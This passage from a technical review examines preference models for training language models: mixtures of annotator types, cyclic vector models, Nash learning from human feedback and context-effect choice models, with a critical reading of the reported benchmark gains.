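The fuller results in the appendix are less favourable. DPO with the same Pythia model wins 58.7% on PRISM instead of 51.1%, which cuts the gamma version's gain to about 5 points. With 425 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The log-normal version won 63.5% with a distribution that stayed fixed throughout training and 61.0% with a learned one. For the gamma version, learning the distribution raised Pythia's win rate from 49.7% to 64.0% but did not help Llama (69.3% to 68.3%). So it is unclear how much of the gain comes from learning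 about heterogeneity.

The paper also reports larger preference margins (gaps in log-probability between chosen and rejected answers) across demographic groups. This is only weak evidence that the policy serves those groups better, because MixDPO needs a larger margin to fit the same choice rate. It averages logistic curves, and that average is flatter than a single curve with the average β.

Imai and colleagues also propose the learned variance of β as a measure of a dataset's heterogeneity, because it fell lower on HH-RLHF than on the other two datasets. But the mean of β was also lower on HH-RLHF. For a gamma distribution with a fixed shape parameter, halving the mean cuts the variance to a quarter, so the variance could be lower even if people differ just as much relative to the average.

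### Sorting annotators into types

To represent opposed preferences, a model needs types that can rank answers differently. Chidambaram and colleagues do this with EM-DPO, which trains one policy per type. The probability that annotator i belongs to type k is

γᵢₖ ∝ wₖ × (the product of the probabilities that type k gives to annotator i's choices)

Suppose two types are equally common, and an annotator has made three choices. These choices have probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8 under the first type, and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3 under the second. The products are 0.336 and 0.060, so the annotator belongs to the first type with a probability of 85%. All three labels then have a weight of 0.85 in training the first type's policy and 0.15 in training the second's. The algorithm repeats these two steps, computing the probabilities and training the policies, starting from a rough grouping by K-means, a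 standard clustering method.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested EM-DPO on simulated annotators from four countries, whose choices followed national opinion polls. They used 1,500 annotators for training, with 32 questions each. The table shows how often the best policy for each country ranked new pairs correctly.

| Method | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
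| Single DPO policy | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% | 73.0% |
| K-means groups, then DPO | 70.2% | 71.8% | 74.7% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| EM-DPO | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% | 73.5% |
| Countries known in advance | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% | 74.0% |

EM-DPO helped Britain, the smallest group, by about 3 points but hurt Indonesia and Mexico. Its average gain was half a point, and even knowing the countries added only one point. In a simulation with three personalities, a single DPO policy reached 67% on the third, slightly better than EM-DPO with either pairs or triples.

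EM-DPO produced larger reward gaps than training with known countries, such as 1.62 against 1.18 for Pakistan. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that it may have found structure within countries, but the simulated annotators from each country all drew their answers from the same national distribution, so there was no such structure. Larger gaps without higher accuracy look more like overconfidence. The researchers also chose the best policy for each country by its reward gap on the test data, which favours methods that train several policies.

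### How many types a ranking can reveal

In *MoPLEx*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) fit types to rankings instead of pairs. Each type follows a Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings by using a logit to pick the best answer, then the best of the rest, and so on. They adapt an earlier proof to show that a mixture of k types is not identifiable from rankings of m answers when m ≤ 2k − 1. Identifying two types therefore requires at least four answers per ranking, and identifying four types requires at least eight.

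Their example with four answers shows how short rankings can fail to distinguish two different populations of annotators. Suppose half the annotators rank A > B > C > D and half rank B > A > D > C. If each annotator ranks only three of the answers, the results look the same as if half ranked A > B > D > C and half B > A > C > D. Rankings of three show that annotators disagree about A and B and about C and D, but not whether those who prefer A to B are the ones who prefer C to D.

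The limit of 2k − 1 is consistent with the theorem that choices among three options identify any number of types. The limit applies to one fixed set of answers, each with its own reward, while the theorem assumes that rewards are linear in features that vary across many sets. A neural network that shares parameters across prompts falls between these two cases.

When rankings are too short, Li and colleagues add answers from the base model and assume that they rank below the originals. When they checked this with trained ranking models, over 81% of the added answers scored lower. They also prove that enough added answers make the mixture identifiable, but the proof assumes that annotators produced each longer ranking by choosing their top answers from the whole set. Annotators never saw the added answers, so the assumed positions of those answers contain no information about how annotators'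 tastes differ.

MoPLEx nevertheless did much better than the alternatives on UltraFeedback, where the four "types" were four criteria for scoring the same answers, such as helpfulness and honesty.

| Method | Correct type | Correct order of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Single DPO model | Not applicable | 58.2% |
| EM-DPO | 26.9% | 59.3% |
| MoPLEx | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| MoPLEx without added answers | Not reported | 70.7% |
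| MoPLEx with pairs instead of rankings | Not reported | 71.6% |
| MoPLEx with a single type | Not reported | 65.5% |

Using several types added about 10 points, and the extra answers added about 4. MoPLEx with pairs still beat EM-DPO by 12 points, although both fit a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, so much of MoPLEx's advantage must come from other differences in training.

Li and colleagues also sorted choices from a dataset called Persona into 12 demographic profiles, with 57% accuracy. Each example was a single choice between two answers. If the profiles are equally common and the text contains no clues to them, one binary choice can identify the right profile at most 2 times in 12, or 17%. The prompts or answers must have contained such clues, so this result doesn't show that the method can infer types from preferences.

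### Skipping the mixture

A developer who wants only the average preference may not need to find annotator types. When tastes are symmetric, the majority prefers the option with the higher mean utility. The sign estimator by Aouad and colleagues uses this to fit a reward that orders as many labelled pairs as possible correctly, regardless of the size of the gaps. The exact number of wrongly ordered pairs is too hard to optimise, so in practice they use a smooth approximation that becomes steeper during training.

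In the earlier simulation with 200 personas, this method cut disagreement with the population average from about 12% of pairs to 8% and also reduced the angle between the learned reward vector and the true average from 63° to 41°. The personas did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the method tolerates some departure from it. In a later version of the paper, Aouad and colleagues report that, on real human feedback, the method also predicted preferences better than standard training and several models with explicit groups.

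For linear rewards, the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of labels, so halving it takes eight times as many labels, compared with four times as many at the usual square-root rate. But for methods that estimate the whole taste distribution, the error can shrink at a rate of n^(−1/d), where n is the number of labels and d is the number of features. With ten features, halving the error would take about a thousand times as many labels.

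The sign estimator's ranking also depends less on which answers developers sample. In the colour example, it ranks blue first no matter how often green appears, because most people prefer blue to red. But when majority preferences form a cycle, the ranking that contradicts the fewest labels again depends on how often each pair occurs.

The sign estimator doesn't fix the two-group example that Aouad and colleagues use to criticise standard training. Tastes in that example are not symmetric, and 52.6% of labels favour the answer with negative mean utility, so the estimator favours it too. It also leaves the scale of the rewards undetermined. For linear rewards, developers can compensate by adjusting the weight of the KL penalty, but in general the method recovers only the order of the answers.

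### Types in AI and human choices

Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture to the AI choices that had violated strong stochastic transitivity. Each component has its own Bradley-Terry scores and a probability α of choosing at random:

P(A beats B) = α/2 + (1 − α) σ(score of A − score of B)

The model allows up to five components and favours using few. When the researchers held out a fifth of the pairs at a time, the mixture predicted the held-out choices at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model in most cases. The gains were largest for half-lives and the car dilemmas, where the fits also tended to have several components.

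For the car dilemmas, they also fitted human judgments from an earlier experiment. One component (59% weight) protected children and pregnant women, another (26%) protected doctors and executives at their expense, and the remaining 15% had no clear interpretation. Gemma 4 31B had a single component that resembled the largest human one (rank correlation 0.68).

The human components may not correspond to types of people. The model draws a component for each comparison without using the respondent's identity, so the fit doesn't show whether people differ from each other or change their minds. Opposed components are also easy to confuse with noise. Suppose 59% of choices follow one set of scores, 26% follow its exact opposite and 15% are coin flips. Since σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t), the choice rate is 0.335 + 0.33σ(t), the same as for a single component with 67% coin flips (α = 0.67). The two large human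 components are not exact opposites, so the data provide some evidence for separating them from noise. Several choices from each respondent would provide much stronger evidence.

Some components of the AI choices are clearly not values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third by population among 50 cities in components with weights of 29% and 12%, but 41st in its largest component. In tests on simulated data, the method recovered up to four components well but was less accurate with five. Several estimates for the AI models are close to five components, and four of the 29 fits converged poorly. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise could look like several components.

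### How mixtures over-fit

A mixture model can split a uniform population into types that don't exist. Suppose every annotator chooses A over B 80% of the time and supplies one label. A model in which 80% of annotators always choose A and 20% always choose B fits the data equally well, so EM can group annotators by the label they happened to give. Each group then looks unanimous, which causes saturation, and the policy trained on the B group learns an extreme preference for B that no annotator has.

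Two labels per annotator would expose the mistake, because 32% of annotators would choose A once and B once, while the false model predicts that none would. But two labels are too few to identify each annotator's type reliably. If one type chooses the shorter answer 70% of the time and an equally common type chooses it 30% of the time, two labels identify the right type only 70% of the time. This rises to 84% with five labels and to about 99% with the 32 used in the test of EM-DPO. Prolific's dataset had only about two decisive votes per person, which may be why hidden classes did not improve predictions there.

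More types also leave fewer labels for each. Aouad and colleagues gave an EM method five labels from each of 4,000 simulated annotators. Two types improved on standard training, but three and five did worse than two, and the sign estimator beat them all without using annotator identities. Although the population contained 200 personas, there were too few labels to estimate five types with 2,880 coefficients each. Aouad and colleagues note that EM may also have settled on a poor solution.

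EM can converge to different solutions from different starting points, as Chidambaram and colleagues warn, so a developer should run it several times and check whether the same annotators are grouped together each time. Inferring each annotator's type from some of their labels and predicting the rest is a better test than measuring the fit to the training labels. If a single reward predicts the held-out labels equally well, the types are not useful.

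### One policy or several

Developers who know the types still have to decide what to train, and the example with two types and a cycle shows how much this choice matters. In the table, each type's least preferred answer has a utility of zero. Regret is how much lower a type's utility is for an answer than for its favourite.

| Answer | Prefer long (60%) | Prefer short (40%) | Mean utility | Lowest utility | Largest regret |
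|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 10 | 4.0 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Paragraph | 1.2 | 5 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 5 |
| Full page | 2.4 | 0 | 1.4 | 0 | 10 |

Maximising the mean utility selects the short answer, while maximising the lowest utility selects the paragraph. But adding 6 to all the utilities of the people who prefer long answers would give the short answer the highest minimum without changing anyone's choices. Regret doesn't depend on such constants, so it is a better basis for protecting the worst-off type. It does depend on which answers are available, because each type's regret is measured against its favourite among them. It also gives more weight to people who choose consistently, whether or not they care more.

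Chidambaram and colleagues train a single policy to minimise the largest regret. On the opinion data, its largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for a single DPO policy and 3.54 for picking one of the type-specific policies at random. In the personality simulation, the figures were 3.44, 4.14 and 6.26. However, they measured regret for the types that EM-DPO inferred, using the rewards implied by its own policies, so these results do not guarantee low regret for real groups. The results for the personality simulation, for example, list four types, although there were only three personalities.

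Minimising the largest regret can also mean randomising between answers. In the wine-stain example, a policy that gives the short answer 81% of the time and the full page 19% of the time lowers the largest average regret from 2.4 to 1.9. Both types of user do reasonably well on average, but each user sometimes gets the answer meant for the other type.

Separate policies avoid this compromise if the developer can tell which type a new user belongs to. Asking users about a preference such as length is probably easier than inferring it from their past choices. Separate policies could do harm on questions with a correct answer, because a type may consist of people who share a misconception, and a policy trained on their labels would repeat it to them.

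## Preference models that allow cycles and context effects

Mixtures of annotator types assume that an annotator has a single ranking of all the answers at the moment of choosing, so they can't fit the 70% cycle among A, B and C or predict that a decoy will raise another answer's share. Dropping this assumption removes the misspecification bias, but a model that can fit any pattern of choices can also fit patterns that arose by chance.

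The simplest alternative is a model that takes both answers as input and predicts which one annotators will choose. It can represent any cycle, but comparing 500 answers with each other takes 124,750 runs, whereas a reward model scores each answer once and needs only 500. The prediction can also change when the two answers swap places.

### Vectors instead of scores

Chen and Joachims proposed a cheaper model in 2016, for games in which a player's style may suit some opponents better than others. Each player has two vectors, an attacking "blade" and a defending "chest", and the log-odds that A beats B are

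blade_A · chest_B − blade_B · chest_A

Swapping the players reverses the sign, a property called skew-symmetry. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that utility theorists had already used skew-symmetric functions to allow cycles.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, brought the idea to language models as the General Preference Model. A language model reads each answer once and outputs a vector. With two dimensions, the log-odds that A = (a₁, a₂) beats B = (b₁, b₂) are

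a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

If all vectors have length one, this is the sine of the angle from A to B. An answer therefore beats every answer less than half a turn ahead of it. To build a cycle, space three answers evenly around the circle:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

B is 120° ahead of A, C is 120° ahead of B, and A is 120° ahead of C. The sine of 120° is 0.87, and σ(0.87) is 70%, so the model reproduces the 70% cycle almost exactly.

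Models with more dimensions apply the same formula to each pair of coordinates, weight the results according to the prompt and add them up. Bradley-Terry is the special case in which each answer's vector has the form (r, 1), because the formula then gives r_A − r_B.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues prove that the model can fit any table of log-odds if it has enough dimensions. Two dimensions are enough for three answers. Ten answers have 45 pairwise choice rates. If the vectors can be any length, the model has 17 free parameters to fit these rates with two dimensions, 30 with four and 45 with ten, compared with nine for Bradley-Terry.

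### An answer that beats a whole cycle

Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but all prefer a fourth answer, D, to any of these. No two-dimensional vector for D can represent these preferences, because D beats only the answers in the half-circle ahead of it, while A, B and C are spread around the whole circle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this for cycles of any length in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*.

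They also claim that no fixed number of dimensions is enough for every cycle, which is true only in a narrow sense. Their proof repeats each answer's two-dimensional vector in every pair of dimensions, so no vector for D can beat every answer in the cycle. But training can choose other vectors, and the same proof gives a four-dimensional arrangement in which D beats a cycle of any length, with two dimensions for the cycle and two for D's advantage. A larger model runs out of dimensions only if it must match exact choice rates in a cycle complicated enough to need them all.

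Huang and colleagues' solution, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, adds an ordinary reward to the vector score:

log-odds of A over B = r_A − r_B + cyclic term

If D has a reward of 2, the others have 0 and the cyclic term stays between −1 and 1, D beats each of them at least 73% of the time. The cycle among the others is unaffected. With two cyclic dimensions, the hybrid is a special case of a four-dimensional vector model whose vectors can have any length, so the vector model can represent every pattern the hybrid can. Any advantage the hybrid has must come from making a clear winner easier to learn.

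To test this, Huang and colleagues built sets of four answers with one clear winner and a cycle among the other three. The models learned the winner first, which raised accuracy from about 50% to 75%. The hybrid and a four-dimensional vector model then learned the cycle, but a two-dimensional vector model did not. The hybrid learned the winner faster than the four-dimensional model and ended with higher accuracy. A model that gives each answer a single reward could get at most five of the six pairs right, or 83%.

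### What to write when no answer wins

A model that represents a cycle doesn't tell the developer which answer the policy should give. If the policy always writes A in the 70% cycle, a rival that always writes C will beat it 70% of the time. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, propose choosing the policy that does best against its strongest rival:

π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum over rivals π′ of P(π beats π′)

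This is the Nash policy, and von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that no other policy beats it more than half the time. In the 70% cycle, the Nash policy writes each answer a third of the time. A policy that always writes A ties when the Nash policy also writes A, beats B 70% of the time and beats C 30% of the time, for an average of 50%.

If one answer beats every other by majority, the Nash policy always writes it. In the colour example it chooses blue however often green appears, whereas the Bradley-Terry reward switched to red when green was common. Adding a copy of C to the cycle also leaves A and B with a third each, because C and its copy share the remaining third. The Nash policy therefore avoids the most serious fault of a single reward, its dependence on which answers the developer samples. But this requires the choice rate for every pair. If the developer never compares A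 with C, a model that reads both answers still has to predict which one annotators prefer.

When the cycle is uneven, the Nash policy may not favour the response with the best average record. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 60%. A has the best average record, but the Nash policy writes C two thirds of the time and A and B one sixth each. If it favoured A, a rival could exploit it by writing C. Guarding against this makes sense when there is an opponent, but a user who reads a single answer isn't trying to exploit the policy.

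Munos and colleagues argue that Nash policies also represent diverse annotators better. In their example, the combined preferences of three groups of nearly equal size form a cycle. A slight change in group sizes switches the policy trained on a single reward from always giving one answer to always giving another, while the Nash policy changes only slightly. But the comparison leaves out the KL penalty. With nearly equal rewards, a penalised policy would stay close to the reference model and wouldn't switch abruptly either.

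The Nash policy also ignores strength of preference. In the earlier two-group example, where 52.6% of choices favoured an answer with negative mean utility, it always gives that answer unless training includes a KL penalty. With a penalty weight of 0.1, it multiplies the odds of that answer by about 1.3, whereas training on the Bradley-Terry reward multiplies them by 2.8. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the penalty also guarantees a single equilibrium, so the developer doesn't have to choose between several.

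Developers look for the Nash policy through self-play. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, a preference model compares them, and training raises the probability of those that win more than half their comparisons. When preferences are cyclic, training can keep shifting between answers. If the policy writes A too often, C wins more comparisons and training shifts toward C, then B, then A again. The convergence proofs by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues therefore apply to the average of all the policies produced during training, although both papers evaluate individual rounds. Munos and colleagues propose Nash-MD, which compares the policy with a blend of itself and the initial model. They prove that the latest policy converges, provided that every answer has its own freely adjustable probability.

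### Whether the gains come from cycles

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested their vector model on cycles built from the ratings in UltraFeedback. They changed the criterion between pairs, so that A might beat B on honesty while B beat C on helpfulness. The vector model predicted 100% of these preferences, and Bradley-Terry predicted 50% to 63%. A single reward can get at most two of the three pairs in a cycle right, so 63% is close to the best possible, although they describe the Bradley-Terry result as random guessing.

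These cycles show that the vector model can fit cyclic labels, but not that annotators produce them. An annotator who kept to one criterion would not have made these choices. The datasets had only 216 to 363 examples, and the models trained on them for 50 passes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues say they measured accuracy on the training dataset but with different pairs, so it is unclear how much of the result is memorisation.

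On RewardBench, their best vector model based on Gemma 2B scored 82.3%, compared with 74.9% for Bradley-Terry. Cycles can't explain this gain, because each question in RewardBench has one chosen and one rejected answer. Even on data with cycles, a 7-point gain from allowing them would be surprising. Jahan and colleagues found that roughly 3% to 11% of the AI-judged triads in their tests were cyclic. With three answers per prompt, a model that gives each answer a single reward must get one of the three pairs wrong in each cyclic triad, so allowing cycles could raise accuracy by only about 1 to 4 points, even if every cycle were real.

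Much of the gain probably came from a weak baseline. When Huang and colleagues retrained all the models with the same loss scaling, Bradley-Terry rose to 79.8%, while the two-dimensional vector model barely changed, from 80.3% to 81.0%. The gap fell from 5.5 points to 1.2. In the original experiments, the vector model's loss divided scores by 0.1, but the Bradley-Terry loss given in the paper has no such factor, which may explain why the original gap was larger.

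Huang and colleagues' main test was RewardBench 2. In most of its domains, a model has to pick the best of four answers. The "ties" questions have several correct answers and test whether the model prefers all of them to the wrong ones.

| Preference model | Gemma 2B, average | Gemma 2B, ties | Llama 8B, average | Llama 8B, ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.9% | 37.3% | 70.1% | 73.5% |
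| Vectors, two dimensions | 55.3% | 38.2% | 70.1% | 71.6% |
| Vectors, four dimensions | 56.4% | 37.3% | 69.7% | 73.5% |
| Hybrid, two cyclic dimensions | 57.6% | 39.2% | 71.0% | 74.5% |
| Hybrid, four cyclic dimensions | 57.1% | 39.2% | 70.7% | 74.5% |

The best hybrid beats the best earlier model by 1.23 points with Gemma and 0.85 with Llama. Huang and colleagues emphasise its lead on ties, but that lead is one question out of 102 for each base model. The largest gain with Gemma was 2.4 points, in the Focus domain. With Llama, the two-dimensional hybrid scored 4.4 points lower than Bradley-Terry on maths.

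Given the number of questions in each domain, the averages have standard errors of about 1.3 points. Comparing models on the same questions is somewhat more precise, but gains this small could still be due to chance. Small design changes also affected scores as much as the cyclic term did. Removing the prompt-dependent weighting lowered the two-dimensional Gemma hybrid's score by 1.1 points. The study's best Llama result, 71.3%, came from a four-dimensional hybrid without the limit on vector length, although that limit was supposed to help.

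A possible explanation is that the cyclic term acts as a second reward. The term is purely cyclic only if the answers' vectors average to zero, but in the Gemma hybrid with two cyclic dimensions they averaged about (0.13, −0.51). With this average, an answer's mean cyclic score against the other answers can reach about half the largest possible cyclic score, so the term can favour some answers over the rest as an ordinary reward would. Extra parameters are an unlikely explanation, since the output layer for a six-dimensional vector adds only about 12,000 weights to a network with two billion.

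The policy experiments support this explanation. Huang and colleagues trained policies in three rounds of self-play, gradually shifting weight from the reward to the cyclic term. In their recommended setting, the cyclic term's weight rose from 0 in the first round to 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third, while the reward's weight fell from 2 to 1.58. The table shows the final policy's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0.

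| Weights in the three rounds | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Before self-play | 33.1% |
| Cyclic term reversed, reward strengthened | 40.2% |
| Mostly reward (recommended) | 41.9% |
| Equal weights | 40.6% |
| Mostly cyclic term | 38.7% |
| Reward reversed, cyclic term strengthened | 37.3% |

In the second row, the cyclic term had a negative weight in every round, so the policy trained against it and still did about as well as with equal weights. In the last row, the policy trained against the reward in every round and still improved by four points. A purely cyclic term is unlikely to have produced that improvement, so the term probably contained much of the same information about quality as the reward. With about 800 prompts, differences of one or two points mean little, but the test gives no evidence that modelling cycles improved the policy.

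Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also trained policies with both kinds of preference model. Policies trained with the vector model beat those trained with Bradley-Terry in all 12 comparisons of raw AlpacaEval win rate, judged by GPT-4 Turbo, but lost ten of them after the length correction. In one case, the vector model's policy wrote 3,249 tokens per answer, compared with 1,969 for Bradley-Terry. The researchers suggest that the vectors capture the value of thorough answers. Over-optimisation of length would produce the same pattern, and the length-corrected results make it the more likely explanation.

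To help test whether modeling cycles produces the gain, researchers could replace the cyclic term with a second ordinary reward of similar size and train both models on the same labels. If the gain remained, cycles would not be responsible for it. Neither paper reports this control.

### Whether a cyclic term memorises noise

*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) raises the question of why we shouldn't always use the model with fewer assumptions, since we don't know whether a person's preferences are transitive. One reason is that transitivity lets labels on some pairs correct errors on others. If many annotators choose A over B and B over C, a Bradley-Terry model will assign a low probability to a single label for C over A, but a model that allows any cycle has no basis for doing so.

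With a 20% error rate and one label per pair, 16% of triads are cyclic even if every annotator has the same ranking. For these triads, Bradley-Terry predicts 50% for all three pairs, which is underconfident, but a two-dimensional vector model can fit all three labels. If the vectors' length is unlimited, the vector model memorises all three labels, including at least one that is wrong, and its predicted probability for each label saturates near 100%.

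Limiting the length of the vectors caps the score, but the cap can be very high. In the loss that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues use, dividing the score by 0.1 turns 0.87 into log-odds of 8.7, or a probability of 99.98%. The prompt-dependent weights can raise the cap further.

When each prompt has only two answers, the cyclic term doesn't make individual labels easier to memorise, because Bradley-Terry can already fit any single label by increasing one reward gap. But we can't tell from the labels whether the cyclic term is right, because no prompt has a closed loop of comparisons. The network may learn cycles between types of answer, such as short, medium and long ones, from comparisons on different prompts. These cycles could reflect real preferences or just differences between the prompts.

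Lee and Chen (2025) take a more cautious approach in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*. They assume that the log-odds have an approximately low-dimensional structure. This assumption limits how many accidental cycles the model can fit, although the model may also miss real cycles that are rare. They estimate the log-odds by convex optimisation, which avoids the poor local solutions that earlier vector models could get stuck in. Their method beat Bradley-Terry in simulations and on real data.

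The best protection against over-fitting is to test on pairs that complete a loop. A developer could collect several labels for every pair among three answers, train on two of the pairs and predict the third. If the cyclic term represents real preferences, a model that includes it should predict the third pair better than a model with a single reward. It should have no advantage on simulated labels generated from a single reward, where any cycle arises by chance.

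### When one option changes another's utility

Vector models score two answers at a time, so they can't represent the effect of a third. Context-dependent choice models do this by letting an option's utility depend on what else is available. For an option j in a set S,

utility of j in S = own utility of j + the effect on j of each other option in S + the effect on j of each pair of other options + …

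The choice probabilities then follow the usual logit formula. In the attraction example, a rambling copy of the full page changed an even split to 38% for the short answer and 60% for the full page. The model reproduces this if the copy raises the full page's utility by log(60/38), or about 0.46. For the similarity effect, a near-copy lowers the full page's utility by log 2, or about 0.69, and the full page and its near-copy get 25% each.

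With every term included, the formula can fit any set of choice rates, but with ten options it needs 512 terms for each option. The context-dependent model of Seshadri and colleagues (2019) keeps only the effects of single options. In *DeepHalo*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a neural network in which each layer adds the next level of interaction, so the developer can choose the highest level to include. Because their model learns from the options' features, it could in principle predict the effect of a decoy absent from its training data. They treat the compromise effect as an interaction with two other options, because an answer is in the middle only if there is one on each side.

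These models are closely related to vector models. When annotators see only A and B, the log-odds of A over B are the difference between the answers' own utilities, plus the effect of B on A, minus the effect of A on B. The difference between these two effects reverses its sign when A and B swap places, so it can produce any cycle. *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (2020) treats apparently irrational choices, such as cycles, as rational choices in context. The annotator in the wine-stain example fits this description, because a large difference in reliability draws attention away from length. Pairwise labels alone aren't enough to tell whether a cycle comes from such an effect.

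Pairwise comparisons also can't identify an answer's own utility, which developers usually want because most users see only one answer. If A's own utility were one unit higher but each competing answer lowered it by one more unit, all the pairwise choice rates would stay the same. The same problem arises if every annotator sees three answers, except that each competing answer would lower A's utility by half a unit more. The developer needs choices from sets of different sizes, and has to assume that the same formula gives an answer's utility when it appears alone.

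Ranked-choice preference optimisation, a framework from 2025, trains the policy directly on larger sets of answers. Annotators pick the best answer or rank the top few, and training makes these judgments as likely as possible under a choice model. They provide more information than a single pairwise comparison, but whether the method handles context effects depends on the choice model. The standard logit version assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), so near-copies can still push a less popular idea to the top, as Xu and colleagues showed. Another version assigns probabilities to whole rankings according to their distance from a central one. It can relax IIA, but like any mixture of rankings, it can't reproduce an attraction effect that breaks regularity.

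No study appears to have tested any of these models on judgments of language models' answers after first measuring the context effects. Good predictions on ordinary choice data wouldn't show that a model captures these effects, because a flexible model can also gain accuracy by learning differences in taste or quality. A direct test would randomly assign annotators to see two answers alone or with a third, such as a near-copy or an inferior version of one of them. Tripathi and colleagues' experiment with AI judges came close to this, but a full test would also repeat some sets unchanged to measure noise. Researchers could then fit a context model to part of the data and check whether it predicts the effect of third answers that were not in that part.
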